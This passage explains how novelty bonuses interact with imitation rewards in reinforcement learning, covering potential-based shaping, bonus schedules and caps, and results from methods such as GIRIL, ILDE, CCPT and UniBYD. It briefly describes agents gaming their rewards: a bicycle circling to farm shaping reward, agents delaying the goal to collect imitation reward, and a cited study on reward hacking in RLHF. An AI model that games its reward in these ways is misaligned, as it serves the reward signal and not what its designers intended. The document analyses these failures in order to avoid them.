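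The imitation reward can counteract the novelty bonus. If the adversary has learned to use swerving to identify the learner, the imitation reward lowers Q for that action, and the policy depends on the bonus minus this penalty. With τ = 1, a bonus of 5 and an imitation penalty of 2 leave a net bonus of 3, and the learner swerves 17% of the time instead of 60%. The algorithm's second regulariser penalises the adversary for large rewards, which can weaken this effect.

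The bonus depends on the learner's own history. It equals β·D(s,a), where D measures how far two value functions can differ at (s,a) if they nearly agree on all the data so far. When states and actions are few and distinct, D is about 1/√n after n visits. If b/τ starts at 5, it falls to 0.5 after 100 visits, which brings the probability of swerving to about 0.016, close to the reference policy's 0.01.

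The gradual shift also reduces the total loss from a fading bonus over a training run. When b is small, acting on Q + b instead of Q causes a loss proportional to b²/τ. If b falls as 1/√n, the sum of b over 10,000 visits is about 200, but the sum of b² is about 10. Zhou and colleagues use this property in their analysis, which is why the planning part of their error shrinks as 1/K over K episodes, compared with 1/√K for older methods.

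The constants in the proof are much larger than those in the example. With 100-step episodes, β is above 2,000, so at τ = 1 it would take more than four million visits to bring b/τ down to 1. Until then the bonus can outweigh the reference policy, so a KL penalty in the objective does not guarantee that the policy stays near the demonstrations early in training. The proof's constants are this large because they guard against the worst case, and designers usually choose far smaller ones.

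Even after the bonus has faded, the best policy is a compromise between matching the expert and staying near π_ref, so it is not exactly the expert's. The overall guarantee, an error of order 1/K + 1/N with N demonstrations, applies to this compromise with the regularisation held fixed. Zhou and colleagues caution that the guarantee does not imply the same rate for the ordinary gap between learner and expert.

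### Small departures add up

A shift that looks harmless at one step can matter over an episode. Suppose the reference policy swerves only once in 10,000 steps, and the same bonus is on offer at each of 100 steps:

| b/τ | Chance per step, if the reference is 1% | Chance per step, if the reference is 0.01% | Chance of at least one swerve in 100 steps, if the reference is 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
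| 0 | 1% | 0.01% | 1% |
| 0.5 | 1.6% | 0.016% | 1.6% |
| 3 | 17% | 0.20% | 18% |
| 5 | 60% | 1.5% | 77% |

At b/τ = 5, the learner avoids the swerve at more than 98% of steps, yet most episodes contain one. If one swerve is enough to put the car in the ditch, the per-step figure makes the learner look much safer than it is.

Bonuses also accumulate along a route, because Q includes future rewards. Suppose each step on the verge earns a bonus of only 0.05, and the car can stay there for 100 steps by steering as π_ref would, without incurring any further KL penalty. With τ = 1, a single bonus would raise the odds of swerving by about 5%, but 100 of them add 5 to Q and multiply the odds by about 148. A designer who compares the bonus and the penalty at a single step can miss this effect.

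### Bonuses that fade and bonuses that last

Both effects are temporary if the bonus fades, and permanent if it doesn't. A bonus fades if the novelty measure keeps learning from the learner's visits and its value falls to zero once there is nothing left to learn:

| Bonus | Compares the state with | After many repeat visits |
|---|---|---|
| Visit count, 1/√n | The learner's whole history | Falls towards zero |
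| Disagreement among models | The learner's whole history | Falls towards zero |
| Next-state prediction error, model still training | The learner's whole history | Falls to the level of the noise |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | The current batch | Need not fall |
| Prediction error, model fixed on the demonstrations | The demonstrations | Does not fall |

Caron and colleagues prove that a bonus for information gain about the environment's dynamics goes to zero as data accumulate, provided that the model can represent the true dynamics. A policy's value under the combined reward then converges to its value under the original reward. Disagreement among models that predict probabilities estimates expected information gain, so it should fade too.

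It may fade slowly, though. For one class of models, Caron and colleagues give a rate of n^(−1/(2+d/α)), where n is the amount of data, d is the number of dimensions of the state and action together, and α measures how smooth the dynamics are. With α = 2, a tenfold drop takes 1,000 times as much data in two dimensions and a trillion times as much in 20. The rate assumes that the data are collected without deliberately choosing where to look, so active exploration may improve on it.

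The nearest-neighbour bonus behaves differently because it estimates how widely the learner's current visits are spread, so the same spread earns about the same bonus early and late in training. A car that stays in its lane visits states that are close together and earns a small bonus, so the learner always has an incentive to range more widely than the expert did.

When the bonus is the squared prediction error of a model trained on the demonstrations and then fixed, it does not shrink with repeated visits. The expected squared error is the square of the model's average error plus the variance of the outcome, so the policy keeps earning a bonus on an unpredictable stretch of road, even if the expert drove there often.

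A visit-based bonus can also last if visits remain rare. In Montezuma's Revenge, agents with an RND bonus tend to seek out risky situations, a habit known as "dancing with skulls". Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues note in *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) that this happens once the agent has used up the novelty that is easy to reach. This is plausibly because a place where most attempts end in death stays unfamiliar for longer. The gap beside the crash barrier could stay novel to an imitator in the same way.

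### Extra rewards that leave the best policy unchanged

Some extra rewards have no effect on the best policy, whatever their size. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, showed that this is true of rewards of the form

F(s, s') = γ·Φ(s') − Φ(s)

where s' is the next state and Φ, the potential, is any function that assigns a number to each state. Adding up the discounted rewards over N steps cancels every term in the middle:

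Σ_t γ^t·(γ·Φ(s_{t+1}) − Φ(s_t)) = γ^N·Φ(s_N) − Φ(s_0)

If the task continues indefinitely and the potential is bounded, the first term on the right vanishes, leaving −Φ(s_0), which depends only on the learner's starting state. This shifts the Q values of all actions in a state by the same amount, so the best action does not change.

Suppose the verge has a potential of 5, the lane has a potential of 0, and γ is 0.99. Driving onto the verge earns 4.95. Returning to the lane one step later loses 5, or 4.95 after discounting. Staying on the verge loses 0.05 per step, which also totals 4.95 when discounted over an unlimited future. Either way, the car gains nothing overall. An ordinary bonus of 0.1 for each step on the verge is never taken back, and its discounted total over an unlimited stay is 9.9.

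Forbes and colleagues recount a well-known failure of an ordinary extra reward. A simulated bicycle was rewarded for moving towards a goal, and it learned to ride in small circles, collecting reward on the part of each circle that led towards the goal without ever reaching it. If the extra reward had been a difference of potentials, riding away would have lost as much reward as riding closer gained. Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that for any extra reward that isn't a difference of potentials, there are tasks in which it changes the best policy.

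Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* gives another explanation of why potentials are harmless. A learner that receives potential-based rewards makes the same updates as a learner without them whose initial Q values have the potential added. The potential acts as an initial guess about which states are good, and experience corrects it.

A novelty bonus is not naturally potential-based. Without discounting, a potential-based reward sums to zero around any closed loop, so a bonus that is never negative can be potential-based only if it is zero at every step of the loop. Novelty also depends on what the learner has done before, not just on its current state.

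If the bonus in ILDE's objective were potential-based, Int(π) would be the same for every policy, and the best policy would again be the expert's. That would defeat ILDE's purpose of going beyond the expert. But a potential-based bonus would suit a designer who wants novelty to speed up the search without changing its result, and several later methods try to give intrinsic rewards this property.

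*BAMDP Shaping* (Lidayan, Dennis and Russell, 2024) lets the potential depend on the learner's entire history. For example, the potential could be the number of different states visited so far. Once the learner has seen all 500 states of a small world, the extra reward is 0.99·500 − 500 = −5 at every step, whatever the learner does, so it no longer affects the choice of action. Lidayan and colleagues prove that if a potential is bounded and never decreases, the learner can't settle on a policy that gains extra reward at the expense of real reward. Such a potential could reward the car for discovering the verge but not for staying there.

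Other methods use an existing bonus but later subtract what the learner received. In PBIM (Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation), the learner receives its bonuses until the last step of an episode, when it loses all of them, adjusted for discounting. GRM (Generalized Reward Matching), which generalises PBIM, can subtract each bonus sooner, for example a fixed number of steps after the learner received it. Forbes and colleagues prove that both methods preserve the best policy as long as a bonus doesn't depend on later actions. In two small grid-based tasks, the methods kept the learner from settling on a suboptimal policy, and in some cases sped up training.

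The adjustment for discounting becomes a problem in long episodes. With γ = 0.99, cancelling a bonus of 1 from the first step requires a deduction of about 2.7 at the end of 100 steps, but about 23,000 at the end of 1,000. Forbes, Wang and colleagues tested the methods on Montezuma's Revenge, where episodes can be very long (*Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping*, 2025). PBIM never scored a point, and GRM did significantly worse than a plain RND bonus, even with a one-step delay, the best they found. A method that shrank the bonus to zero by halfway through training did well at first, then lost its gains as the bonus disappeared.

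Their alternative, ADOPS, keeps separate estimates of the future task reward and the future bonus for each action. If an action is worse than the current policy on task reward but the bonus makes it look at least as good, ADOPS lowers the bonus until the action looks worse again. If an action is at least as good on task reward but the bonus makes it look worse, ADOPS raises the bonus. The total bonus can still vary with the action, which potential-based methods don't allow. In 20 runs per method, a variant that phases in these corrections as the estimates improve scored significantly higher than plain RND.

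The ADOPS proof assumes accurate value estimates, and the original theorem on potentials assumes a potential that doesn't change during training. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) examines when such guarantees still hold under modern reinforcement learning techniques, including reward rescaling. If the program gives a reward of 5 for entering the verge and then halves the scale of its rewards, it subtracts only 2.5 for leaving, so the two no longer cancel.

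ADOPS is also harder for an imitator to use because it has no equivalent of the score in Montezuma's Revenge, which shows whether an action was worth taking. The imitator would have to rely on the discriminator instead, which has had little data from the states where a novelty bonus tends to be largest.

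## How should the weight on novelty change during training?

A designer who wants novelty early in training and faithful copying at the end can change the bonus weight λ along the way. This matters most for a demonstration-based bonus, which doesn't fade by itself. There are five common rules for setting the novelty reward, where an epoch e is one round of collecting experience and updating the policy:

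| Rule | Novelty reward | What the designer has to supply |
|---|---|---|
| Constant weight | λ·b | One balance that suits the whole run |
| Clock | λ₀·max(0, 1 − e/T)·b | The time T by which exploration should be over |
| Cap | min(λ·b, abs(r)/κ) | The largest bonus to allow, as a fraction 1/κ of the main reward r |
| Progress | λ₀·(1 − p)·b | A measure of progress p, from 0 to 1 |
| Sampling | α/(1 − α)·b, with a new α each episode | The α to use once training is over |

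### A constant weight, and what it multiplies

ML-Agents, a toolkit for training agents in the Unity game engine, uses constant weights. Users can switch on a GAIL reward and a curiosity reward (a prediction-error bonus) together and set a "strength" multiplier for each. Equal strengths don't make the rewards count equally, because the raw rewards may differ in size by a factor of ten or a hundred.

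CCPT, which trains agents to find bugs, has the same difficulty. Sestini and colleagues multiply an RND bonus by α and an imitation reward by 1 − α, and they treat α = 0.5 as the point above which curiosity dominates. The imitation reward always lies between 0 and 1, but the RND bonus is a raw squared error with no fixed scale. If a typical imitation reward is 0.8 and a typical error is 0.1, the two terms contribute equally at α = 0.8/(0.8 + 0.1), or about 0.89. Once training has reduced the error to 0.01, the balance point is about 0.99, so the same α gives novelty less influence as training goes on.

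Dividing the bonus by a running estimate of its spread makes the weight easier to interpret, but it can stop the bonus from fading during training. If the estimate follows recent values closely, it shrinks along with the bonus, and the division restores the bonus to full size.

The average level of a reward matters as well as its spread. *Reinforced Imitation in Heterogeneous Action Space* (Żołna, Rostamzadeh and colleagues, 2019) added a GAIL-style reward to a task reward in navigation problems. The GAIL reward, −log D, is always positive, so an agent collects more of it the longer an episode lasts, and it may walk around the goal without stepping on it. In their grid worlds, reaching the goal gave a reward of 1 and ended the episode. An agent that the discriminator couldn't distinguish from the expert (D = 0.5) would receive 0.69 per step, or about 6.9 over 50 steps at their discount of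 0.9. With the raw reward, training was very unstable and usually failed. Żołna and colleagues fixed this by subtracting either 0.69 or the current batch's average imitation reward. Most novelty bonuses are never negative either, so they also give the agent an incentive to delay the end of an episode.

### Decay on a clock

In the fork example, with a bonus of u = 0.5 on the right-hand road, the learner abandons the expert's road whenever λ is above 4 (λu above 2). Suppose λ starts at 6 and training lasts 1,000 epochs. A linear schedule lowers λ evenly to zero. A cosine schedule, which sets λ to 3·(1 + cos(πe/1000)) at epoch e, lowers it slowly at first, then faster, then slowly again. A staircase schedule keeps λ at 6 for 500 epochs and then sets it to zero. All three have an average weight of 3.

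| Epoch | Linear | Cosine | Staircase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| 200 | 4.8 | 5.4 | 6.0 |
| 400 | 3.6 | 3.9 | 6.0 |
| 600 | 2.4 | 2.1 | 0 |
| 800 | 1.2 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Last epoch at which the right-hand road is best | 333 | 391 | 499 |

The staircase gives the most exploration for the same average weight because none of that weight goes to values too small to change the best policy. A real learner would lag behind these switches because it needs time to find each new best policy.

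The scale of the bonus affects the schedules differently. If u is 1 instead of 0.5, the linear schedule keeps the learner on the unfamiliar road for twice as long, until epoch 666, but the staircase still returns it to the expert's road at epoch 500. If u is 0.3, λu never exceeds 1.8 and the learner never leaves the expert's road under any of the three schedules. Misjudging the scale by less than a factor of two can therefore prevent exploration entirely.

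Dai, Song and colleagues (2025), in *CDE*, compared schedules of these shapes on a language model with four billion parameters. The model learned to solve maths problems from a reward for correct final answers, so this was reinforcement learning and not imitation. The bonus was the model's average surprise at its own answer:

B = −(1/T)·Σ_t log π(o_t | question, o_1 … o_{t−1})

where o_t is the t-th token (a word or piece of a word) and T is the length of the answer. Dai and colleagues had first tried counting visits, by converting each answer to a short code and counting how often each code came up. Most answers fell into the same few codes, so the counts hardly distinguished one line of reasoning from another.

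| Weight on the bonus | Average accuracy on four maths benchmarks |
|---|---|
| No bonus | 48.2% |
| Constant | 48.2% |
| Linear decay | 48.7% |
| Cosine decay | 49.7% |
| Staircase | 50.6% |

The constant weight gave no average improvement, and the randomness of that model's answers kept fluctuating. Dai and colleagues conclude that exploration should be strong early and then stop. The order of the three decaying schedules fits the example of the fork, but the results come from one model trained for 300 steps, and a half-point difference could easily be chance.

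A second bonus in *CDE* worked well without decay. It is the standard deviation among several estimates of the expected reward, each trained on its own sample of the data. With 16 estimators, average accuracy was 48.6%, compared with 46.5% for a baseline trained with a different algorithm. This bonus shrank steadily as the estimates came to agree. The surprise bonus measures only how improbable an answer is under the current policy, so the model can keep earning it by staying uncertain. Whether a bonus needs a decay schedule seems to depend on whether it shrinks on its own.

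The weakness of a fixed schedule is that it reduces the bonus at the same rate whether or not the learner has found anything. In Montezuma's Revenge, an agent whose bonus ran out halfway through training lost its early gains. Tian, Yang and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of a badly set schedule in *UniBYD*, which trains simulated robot hands on recordings of human hands. Their training includes an entropy bonus, which rewards randomness in the actions and falls linearly to zero. On one task, halving the time to zero cut the success rate from 98.5% to 84.5%, while extending it by half left the rate almost unchanged at 98.2%. Stopping late may do more harm with a true novelty bonus, because, unlike an entropy bonus, it directs the hand towards unfamiliar states.

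### Loosening the KL penalty

Where a KL penalty holds the learner near a reference policy π_ref, the designer can also change the balance by lowering the penalty's coefficient τ or by periodically replacing π_ref with the learner's current policy.

In theory, replacing the reference policy with the trained one has the same effect as lowering the KL coefficient τ. The best policy under a KL penalty is proportional to π_ref·exp(r/τ). If that policy becomes the new reference and training starts again, the new best policy is proportional to π_ref·exp(2r/τ), where π_ref is still the original reference. Halving τ would give the same policy. In general, i rounds of training give the same policy as a single round with coefficient τ/i.

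In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) tested whether the two are also alike in practice. They trained language models to summarise Reddit posts, using a reward model (a network that predicts which summary a judge would prefer) and no novelty bonus. For a one-billion-parameter model, a scheduled τ did better than a constant one but worse than periodic resets. The model's summaries beat the reference summaries 78.1% of the time with resets and 62.2% with a constant τ.

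Their explanation is that each round continues well after the reward has stopped rising, and during that time the policy settles into a region where small changes to its parameters hardly affect the reward. The reward model turned out to be more accurate in such regions, so it guided the next round better. However, resets need many more training steps, and they did not always improve scores. On a 1.5-billion-parameter model from another family, the summarisation scores were 82.0% with resets and 82.5% without. In a separate test on following instructions, a three-billion-parameter model scored 49.2% with resets and 52.8% with an ordinary KL penalty.

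Resets would be riskier with a novelty bonus that doesn't fade. In the earlier swerving example, a bonus of 3τ raised the chance of a swerve from 1% to 17%. If the resulting policy becomes the reference, the same bonus raises it to 80%, and after one more reset, to 99%. The penalty is equally strong throughout, but after each reset it no longer applies to the swerving that the learner has already picked up.

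### Capping the bonus

Whatever the schedule, a designer can limit how large the bonus gets. *CDE* combines its decaying weight ω with a cap:

total reward = r + ω·min(|r|/κ, a·B)

Here r is the reward for correctness, and a is a factor that rescales the surprise B. In the experiments κ was 3 and a was 1. If a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one −1, then at ω = 1 a right answer earns between 1 and 1.33, depending on how surprising it is, and a wrong one earns between −1 and −0.67, so no wrong answer can outscore a right one. The bonus reaches its cap when B is 0.33, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 72% per token.

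Even with the cap, rewards still differ among right answers and among wrong ones. A wrong answer that the model was sure of gets the heaviest penalty, and an unfamiliar right answer gets the highest reward. With the bonus, the model stayed more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones throughout training, while without it that difference gradually disappeared.

With the cap and the staircase together, accuracy rose from about 21% to about 23.5% on each of two years of the AIME, an American mathematics competition. The share of 2024 problems solved at least once in 16 attempts rose from 41.9% to 48.5%, a gain of about two problems out of 30. These runs used no KL penalty to keep the model near its starting point.

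A proportional cap fails where the main reward is zero, because the bonus is then zero too. An agent searching a large level for a single distant reward would get no bonus until it found that reward. *CDE* avoids this if wrong answers score −1 instead of 0. It also gives one reward per answer, whereas an agent that receives a capped bonus at each of 100 steps can still collect a large total.

The same cap would be cautious in imitation learning. With GAIL's reward of −log D and κ = 3, the bonus could be at most 0.035 for a state-action pair that the discriminator confidently assigns to the learner (D = 0.9), and at most 0.77 for one that looks like the expert's (D = 0.1). The learner would get most of its novelty reward close to the demonstrations and almost none away from them.

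A constraint can instead apply to the total reward over an episode. Chen, Hong and colleagues (2022) took this approach in *Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization*, which introduced EIPO (Extrinsic-Intrinsic Policy Optimization). With J for an expected total, the problem is

max over π: J_task(π) + J_bonus(π), subject to J_task(π) = max over π′: J_task(π′)

The policy may seek novelty only if it gets as much task reward as the best policy that ignores novelty. In practice, the program trains a second policy on the task reward alone for comparison. If the novelty-seeking policy gets less task reward than the second, a multiplier μ rises in the reward (1 + μ)·r_task + b, which is equivalent to giving the bonus a weight of 1/(1 + μ). At μ = 3, the weight is 0.25. The weight therefore falls when novelty reduces task reward and can rise again afterwards.

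This depends on the second policy being a good comparison. If it never finds any task reward, the first policy can't fall behind it, and the bonus keeps its full weight. An imitator could use the imitation reward instead of the task reward, but the standard would then shift every time the discriminator was retrained.

### Fading the imitation reward as the learner improves

Several robotics systems leave exploration unchanged and lower the weight on imitation once the learner is doing well, because robot hands differ from human hands. In one of UniBYD's tasks, the human holds a mug with three fingers through the handle. The robot's fingers are too wide for that, and a policy that copied the grasp dropped the mug. UniBYD instead learned to put two fingers through the handle and brace the mug with the others.

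UniBYD ties its weights to the success rate over the last 100 episodes:

f = 2·(success rate − 0.2), limited to the range 0 to 1
imitation weight = max(0.2, 1 − f)
goal weight = max(0.2, 3f)

The goal reward is a bonus of 20 for completing the whole task. For at least the first 100 epochs, the imitation weight stays at 1 and the goal weight at 0. After epoch 150, or sooner if the success rate passes 80%, formulas set both weights from the success rate. At a success rate of 20%, the imitation weight is still 1 and the goal weight is 0.2. At 40% they are 0.6 and 1.2, and at 60% they are 0.2 and 2.4. If the success rate drops, the imitation weight goes back up, whereas a schedule based only on training time couldn't respond to the drop.

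Tian and colleagues also change what counts as success. Early in training, an episode fails if the fingertips stray too far from the demonstration. Later, only the object's path and the stability of the grip matter. Without this change, an episode in which the hand found a better grasp would count as a failure, and the imitation weight would rise again. On one task, removing the fading weights cut the success rate from 93.0% to 75.4%, a larger drop than removing either of the other two components tested.

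EaDex uses a more cautious trigger. Zhao, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *EaDex*, recorded human hands with a single depth camera, which is cheap but noisy, and trained simulated pairs of robot hands to open a box, a waffle iron and a mixer. At each cut, the program multiplies the imitation weights by a factor below 1, down to a fixed minimum. It makes a cut only if four conditions hold:

- a minimum number of epochs has passed since training began
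- enough epochs have passed since the last cut
- the recent average reward for touching the object properly is above a threshold
- the recent average episode length is above a threshold

With a factor of 0.9, for example, it would take 22 cuts to bring a weight down to a tenth of its starting value. Unlike UniBYD's, these weights never go back up. Over nine combinations of hand and object, the average success rate was 36.5% with the cuts and 23.5% with fixed weights. The demonstrations, reward design and training budget were the same in both cases, so this is fairly direct evidence for the schedule, though it comes from three random seeds.

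A progress rule can stall if the learner never makes the progress that would trigger it. Żołna and colleagues turn on the imitation reward in each episode with probability 1 − v, where v is the recent success rate. In some of their tests, the expert and learner had no moves in common, as if one moved like a chess king and the other like a knight. One version of the discriminator used consecutive positions and could always distinguish the learner from the expert. The success rate never passed 5%, so the imitation reward stayed on almost all the time, even though it was holding the learner back.

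In all three systems, a task reward replaces the imitation reward as the main incentive during training. Imitation learning proper has no task reward, so lowering the imitation weight lets novelty dominate. If the reward is w·r_imit + b, cutting w from 1 to 0.2 has the same effect on the best policy as raising λ from 1 to 5. At the fork with u = 0.5, that is enough to make the learner abandon the expert's road permanently. An imitator should therefore lower the weight on novelty as it improves, but it has no success rate to measure its improvement. It could instead use how often the discriminator mistakes it for the expert, but a strong novelty bonus keeps the learner easy to recognise, so a rule that lowers the weight only after such mistakes might never lower it.

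### Drawing a new weight for each episode

Żołna and colleagues also give the learner an extra input that indicates whether the imitation reward is on in the current episode. One network can then learn two behaviours, imitating when the input is 1 and pursuing the task reward when it is 0. In a 3D maze based on the game Doom, learners trained this way reached the goal in about 10% fewer steps when they had the same controls as the expert, and up to 50% fewer when they could turn only right.

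CCPT extends the idea from an on/off weight to a continuous one. At the start of each episode, the program draws α between 0 and 1, keeps it fixed throughout, and includes it in the agent's input. The agent also earns a reward of 10 for every step in the goal area, whatever α is. At α = 0 the agent learns to follow the expert's route to the goal, and at high α it learns to find other routes. If the draws are uniform, λ = α/(1 − α) is above 1 in half of all episodes and above 4 in a fifth of them.

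Here the agent is meant to leave the demonstrations. The expert's recordings show how the designers meant players to reach a place, so a very different route there probably involves a bug or an oversight. The designers want the record of everywhere the agent went during training, and the trained agent is a by-product.

Sestini and colleagues tried this in a 3D level about 500 metres square, with moving platforms, lifts and climbable walls. They planted bugs such as walls players could walk through. For each of four hard-to-reach places, they recorded six demonstrations and trained ten agents in parallel.

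| Method | Different states visited (millions) | Bugs found | Bugs flagged automatically |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCPT, α drawn each episode | 1.91 | 13 | 13 |
| Fixed α = 0.5 | 1.14 | 7 | 7 |
| Imitation only | 0.84 | 1 | 0 |
| Curiosity only | 2.39 | 10 | 3 |

The agent trained with curiosity alone covered 25% more ground than the CCPT agent but found fewer bugs. It explored the whole level, while the CCPT agent concentrated on alternatives to the demonstrated routes. In one case, the CCPT agent learned to get over a wall by using a glitch that allowed endless jumps.

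The flagging also depends on the random draws. After training, the program flags episodes with α of at least 0.5 that reached the goal and whose average RND error along the route is above a threshold. Low-α episodes keep visiting the demonstrated routes throughout training, so the RND error stays low there and strange routes stand out. With curiosity alone, the program has no demonstrations to compare routes with, and it flagged only 3 of the 10 bugs that the agents had come across.

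Drawing α from a range of weights did better than fixing it at 0.5. This doesn't show that random draws beat a good schedule, because Sestini and colleagues didn't test one. A schedule that ended in pure imitation would have suited bug-finding poorly, since the search for bugs is useful until the last episode. Continued search is a drawback for a car. With random draws, high values of α are as likely in the last week of training as in the first, so the car would still be driving onto the verge long after it had learned to stay in its lane.

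CCPT needs a separate training run for each place the designers want to check, and it can miss bugs far from any demonstration. Sestini and colleagues were experimenting with a second round that uses the flagged routes as new demonstrations, so the search starts where the previous one ended.

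## What do agents gain by leaving the demonstrations?

CCPT's agents leave the demonstrations to find bugs. A more common aim is to do the demonstrated task better than the demonstrator. Most experiments with this aim use video games or simulated robots, where researchers can hide the true score from the agent during training and then use it to grade the agent.

### Outscoring the demonstrator from one game life

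*Intrinsic Reward Driven Imitation Learning via Generative Model* (Yu, Lyu and Tsang, 2020) introduced an early method of this kind, GIRIL (Generative Intrinsic Reward driven Imitation Learning). The demonstrator was a program trained for 10 million steps on an Atari game's true score. The learner got a recording of the demonstrator's play up to the loss of the first life. Across six games, these recordings ranged from 562 to 1,875 steps.

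GIRIL trains a generative model on the recording. One half of the model, the encoder, takes two consecutive states and produces a code for the action that connects them. The other half, the decoder, takes a state and an action and predicts the next state. The model then stops learning, and the agent plays for 50 million steps with the reward

r = λ·‖ŝ′ − s′‖²

where s′ is the actual next state and ŝ′ is the prediction. This is a demonstration-based bonus, and GIRIL has no imitation reward beside it. The agent nevertheless outscored the demonstrator:

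| Game | Recording (one life) | Demonstrator (full game) | GAIL | VAIL | GIRIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Space Invaders | 600 | 734 | 228 | 549 | 993 |
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 2,448 | 286 | 2,864 | 3,202 |
| Breakout | 305 | 346 | 1 | 36 | 427 |
| Q*bert | 8,150 | 13,442 | 8,737 | 10,862 | 42,706 |
| Seaquest | 440 | 1,899 | 0 | 313 | 2,022 |
| Kung Fu Master | 6,500 | 23,489 | 1,325 | 24,616 | 23,544 |

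The learners' scores are averages over five runs. GIRIL beat the demonstrator's full-game average in all six games, though by only 0.2% in Kung Fu Master. VAIL, a version of GAIL that limits how much information the discriminator can use, beat that average in two. However, the demonstrator had trained for only a fifth as many steps as GIRIL's agent, and might have scored much higher if it had trained for as long on the true score.

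Yu and colleagues attribute part of GIRIL's success to randomness in the reward. GIRIL can mix the encoder's random code into the action before the decoder makes its prediction, so the same step earns different rewards at different times. But the scores in the table come from the version without mixing. At its best setting, mixing raised the Space Invaders score to 1,111. In Q*bert, it lowered the score at every setting tried, to between 23,532 and 38,296.

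### Where ILDE's gain comes from

ILDE's objective rewards departures from the demonstrations. It combines an imitation reward from VAIL, GIRIL's demonstration-based bonus, and the nearest-neighbour bonus, which compares each state with the learner's own recent experience. Zhao and colleagues tested it on six Atari games with even less data than GIRIL had. The learner saw only 10% of a one-life recording, which is about 200 steps in Demon Attack, 26 in Battle Zone and 12 in StarGunner. Zhao and colleagues trained each method for 50 million steps in each of ten runs, then graded the agents on the true game score.

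They also trained agents with some of the rewards removed. In the table below, 1.0 is the demonstrator's score. The last column leaves out Q*bert, which has the highest scores and some of the most variable.

| Rewards the agent received | Average, six games | Average without Q*bert |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only (VAIL) | 0.37 | 0.32 |
| Imitation + nearest-neighbour | 0.64 | 0.42 |
| Imitation + demonstration-based | 3.50 | 3.35 |
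| Demonstration-based only (GIRIL) | 4.87 | 3.40 |
| Demonstration-based + nearest-neighbour | 4.71 | 3.96 |
| All three (ILDE) | 5.33 | 4.14 |

Nearly all of the gain comes from the demonstration-based bonus. Adding it to imitation raises the average score from 0.37 to 3.50 times the demonstrator's, and adding it to imitation with the nearest-neighbour bonus raises the average from 0.64 to 5.33 times. Every combination that includes the demonstration-based bonus averages at least 3.5 times the demonstrator's score.

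The imitation reward contributes much less. Removing it from the full method lowers the average from 5.33 to 4.71, but removing it when the nearest-neighbour bonus is also absent raises the average from 3.50 to 4.87. Most of both changes comes from Q*bert. On the other five games, removing the imitation reward moves the average from 4.14 to 3.96 with the nearest-neighbour bonus and from 3.35 to 3.40 without the bonus. Zhao and colleagues had predicted that an unreliable imitation reward would have no effect. A discriminator trained on 12 steps of expert play is likely to be unreliable, so the result may not hold for longer recordings.

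The nearest-neighbour bonus looks weak without the demonstration-based one, but this may be because the demonstration-based bonus was multiplied by 10 and the nearest-neighbour bonus was not scaled. The comparison also has no agent with the nearest-neighbour bonus alone, so it doesn't show how far an agent could get without using the recorded demonstration.

The runs varied a great deal. These are the averages and standard deviations over ten runs:

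| Game | Demonstrator | ILDE without imitation | ILDE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,918 ± 645 | 11,453 ± 2,416 | 11,453 ± 2,319 |
| Demon Attack | 8,820 ± 2,893 | 60,931 ± 10,376 | 64,498 ± 13,294 |
| Battle Zone | 22,410 ± 5,839 | 43,708 ± 22,733 | 59,109 ± 25,575 |
| Q*bert | 6,246 ± 2,964 | 54,169 ± 68,305 | 70,566 ± 75,310 |
| Krull | 6,520 ± 941 | 27,495 ± 28,773 | 23,716 ± 16,790 |
| StarGunner | 22,495 ± 11,516 | 16,526 ± 32,946 | 25,361 ± 38,557 |

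In Beam Rider and Demon Attack, ILDE is far ahead of the demonstrator. In Q*bert and StarGunner, the standard deviation is larger than the average. Since scores can't be negative, some runs must have done extremely well while many others scored far below the average. With ten runs, the StarGunner average has a standard error of about 12,200, but ILDE leads the demonstrator there by only 2,900. So ILDE's lead over the demonstrator in all six games depends on a result that could easily be chance. The apparent value of the imitation reward in Q*bert could also easily be chance, because the difference of about 16,400 has a standard error of about 32,000.

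The gains on simulated control tasks were smaller. Each learner had four demonstrations and trained for 10 million steps, again in ten runs:

| Task | ILDE | GIRIL | VAIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | −51 ± 15 | −60 ± 24 | −499 ± 183 |
| Hopper | 1,878 ± 690 | 1,447 ± 273 | 1,264 ± 783 |
| Walker2d | 998 ± 694 | 997 ± 575 | 879 ± 825 |
| HumanoidStandup | 77,887 ± 6,123 | 76,134 ± 10,826 | 52,635 ± 6,370 |

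ILDE has the highest average on every task, but it leads GIRIL by only one point on Walker2d. This comparison doesn't include the demonstrators' scores. As a rough guide to what is possible, the experts in Li and colleagues' tests of MB-AIL scored nearly twice as much as ILDE on Hopper and more than four times as much on Walker2d, although the versions of the tasks may differ.

### Did the agent work out what the player wanted?

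Two explanations could account for why these agents outscore their demonstrators. Yu and colleagues hold that an agent can extract a player's intentions from even a very short recording, and that with those intentions and a drive to explore, it will surpass the player. The alternative is that many Atari games happen to reward novelty. In Q*bert, for example, the player hops around a pyramid of cubes to change their colours, and clearing one screen leads to another with different colours. A model that has seen only the first screen will probably predict later ones badly, so an agent that seeks prediction errors has a reason to clear screens, whatever the player intended.

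Zhao and colleagues accept that the second explanation is at least part of the answer. They attribute ILDE's performance both to extrapolating the player's intention and to the fact that seeking novelty tends to raise the true score, and they list ILDE's dependence on the latter as a limitation. They suggest that the smaller gains on control tasks may have the same cause. A walking robot scores by moving forward steadily, but a novelty bonus can also reward it for falling over in unfamiliar ways.

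In a side experiment in Beam Rider, Zhao and colleagues made the demonstrator take random actions some of the time while it was being recorded. ILDE scored 11,453 with no random actions and 10,735 when half were random, which is still more than five times the demonstrator's normal score. They present this as robustness to poor data. It also bears on whether the agent was inferring the player's aim from the player's choices, because replacing half of those choices with random ones should have made the aim harder to infer. A model of how the game responds to actions can learn from random actions as well as from skilful ones. A cleaner test would be to train the model entirely on random play, because if the agent still scored as highly, the player's intentions could not be the reason.

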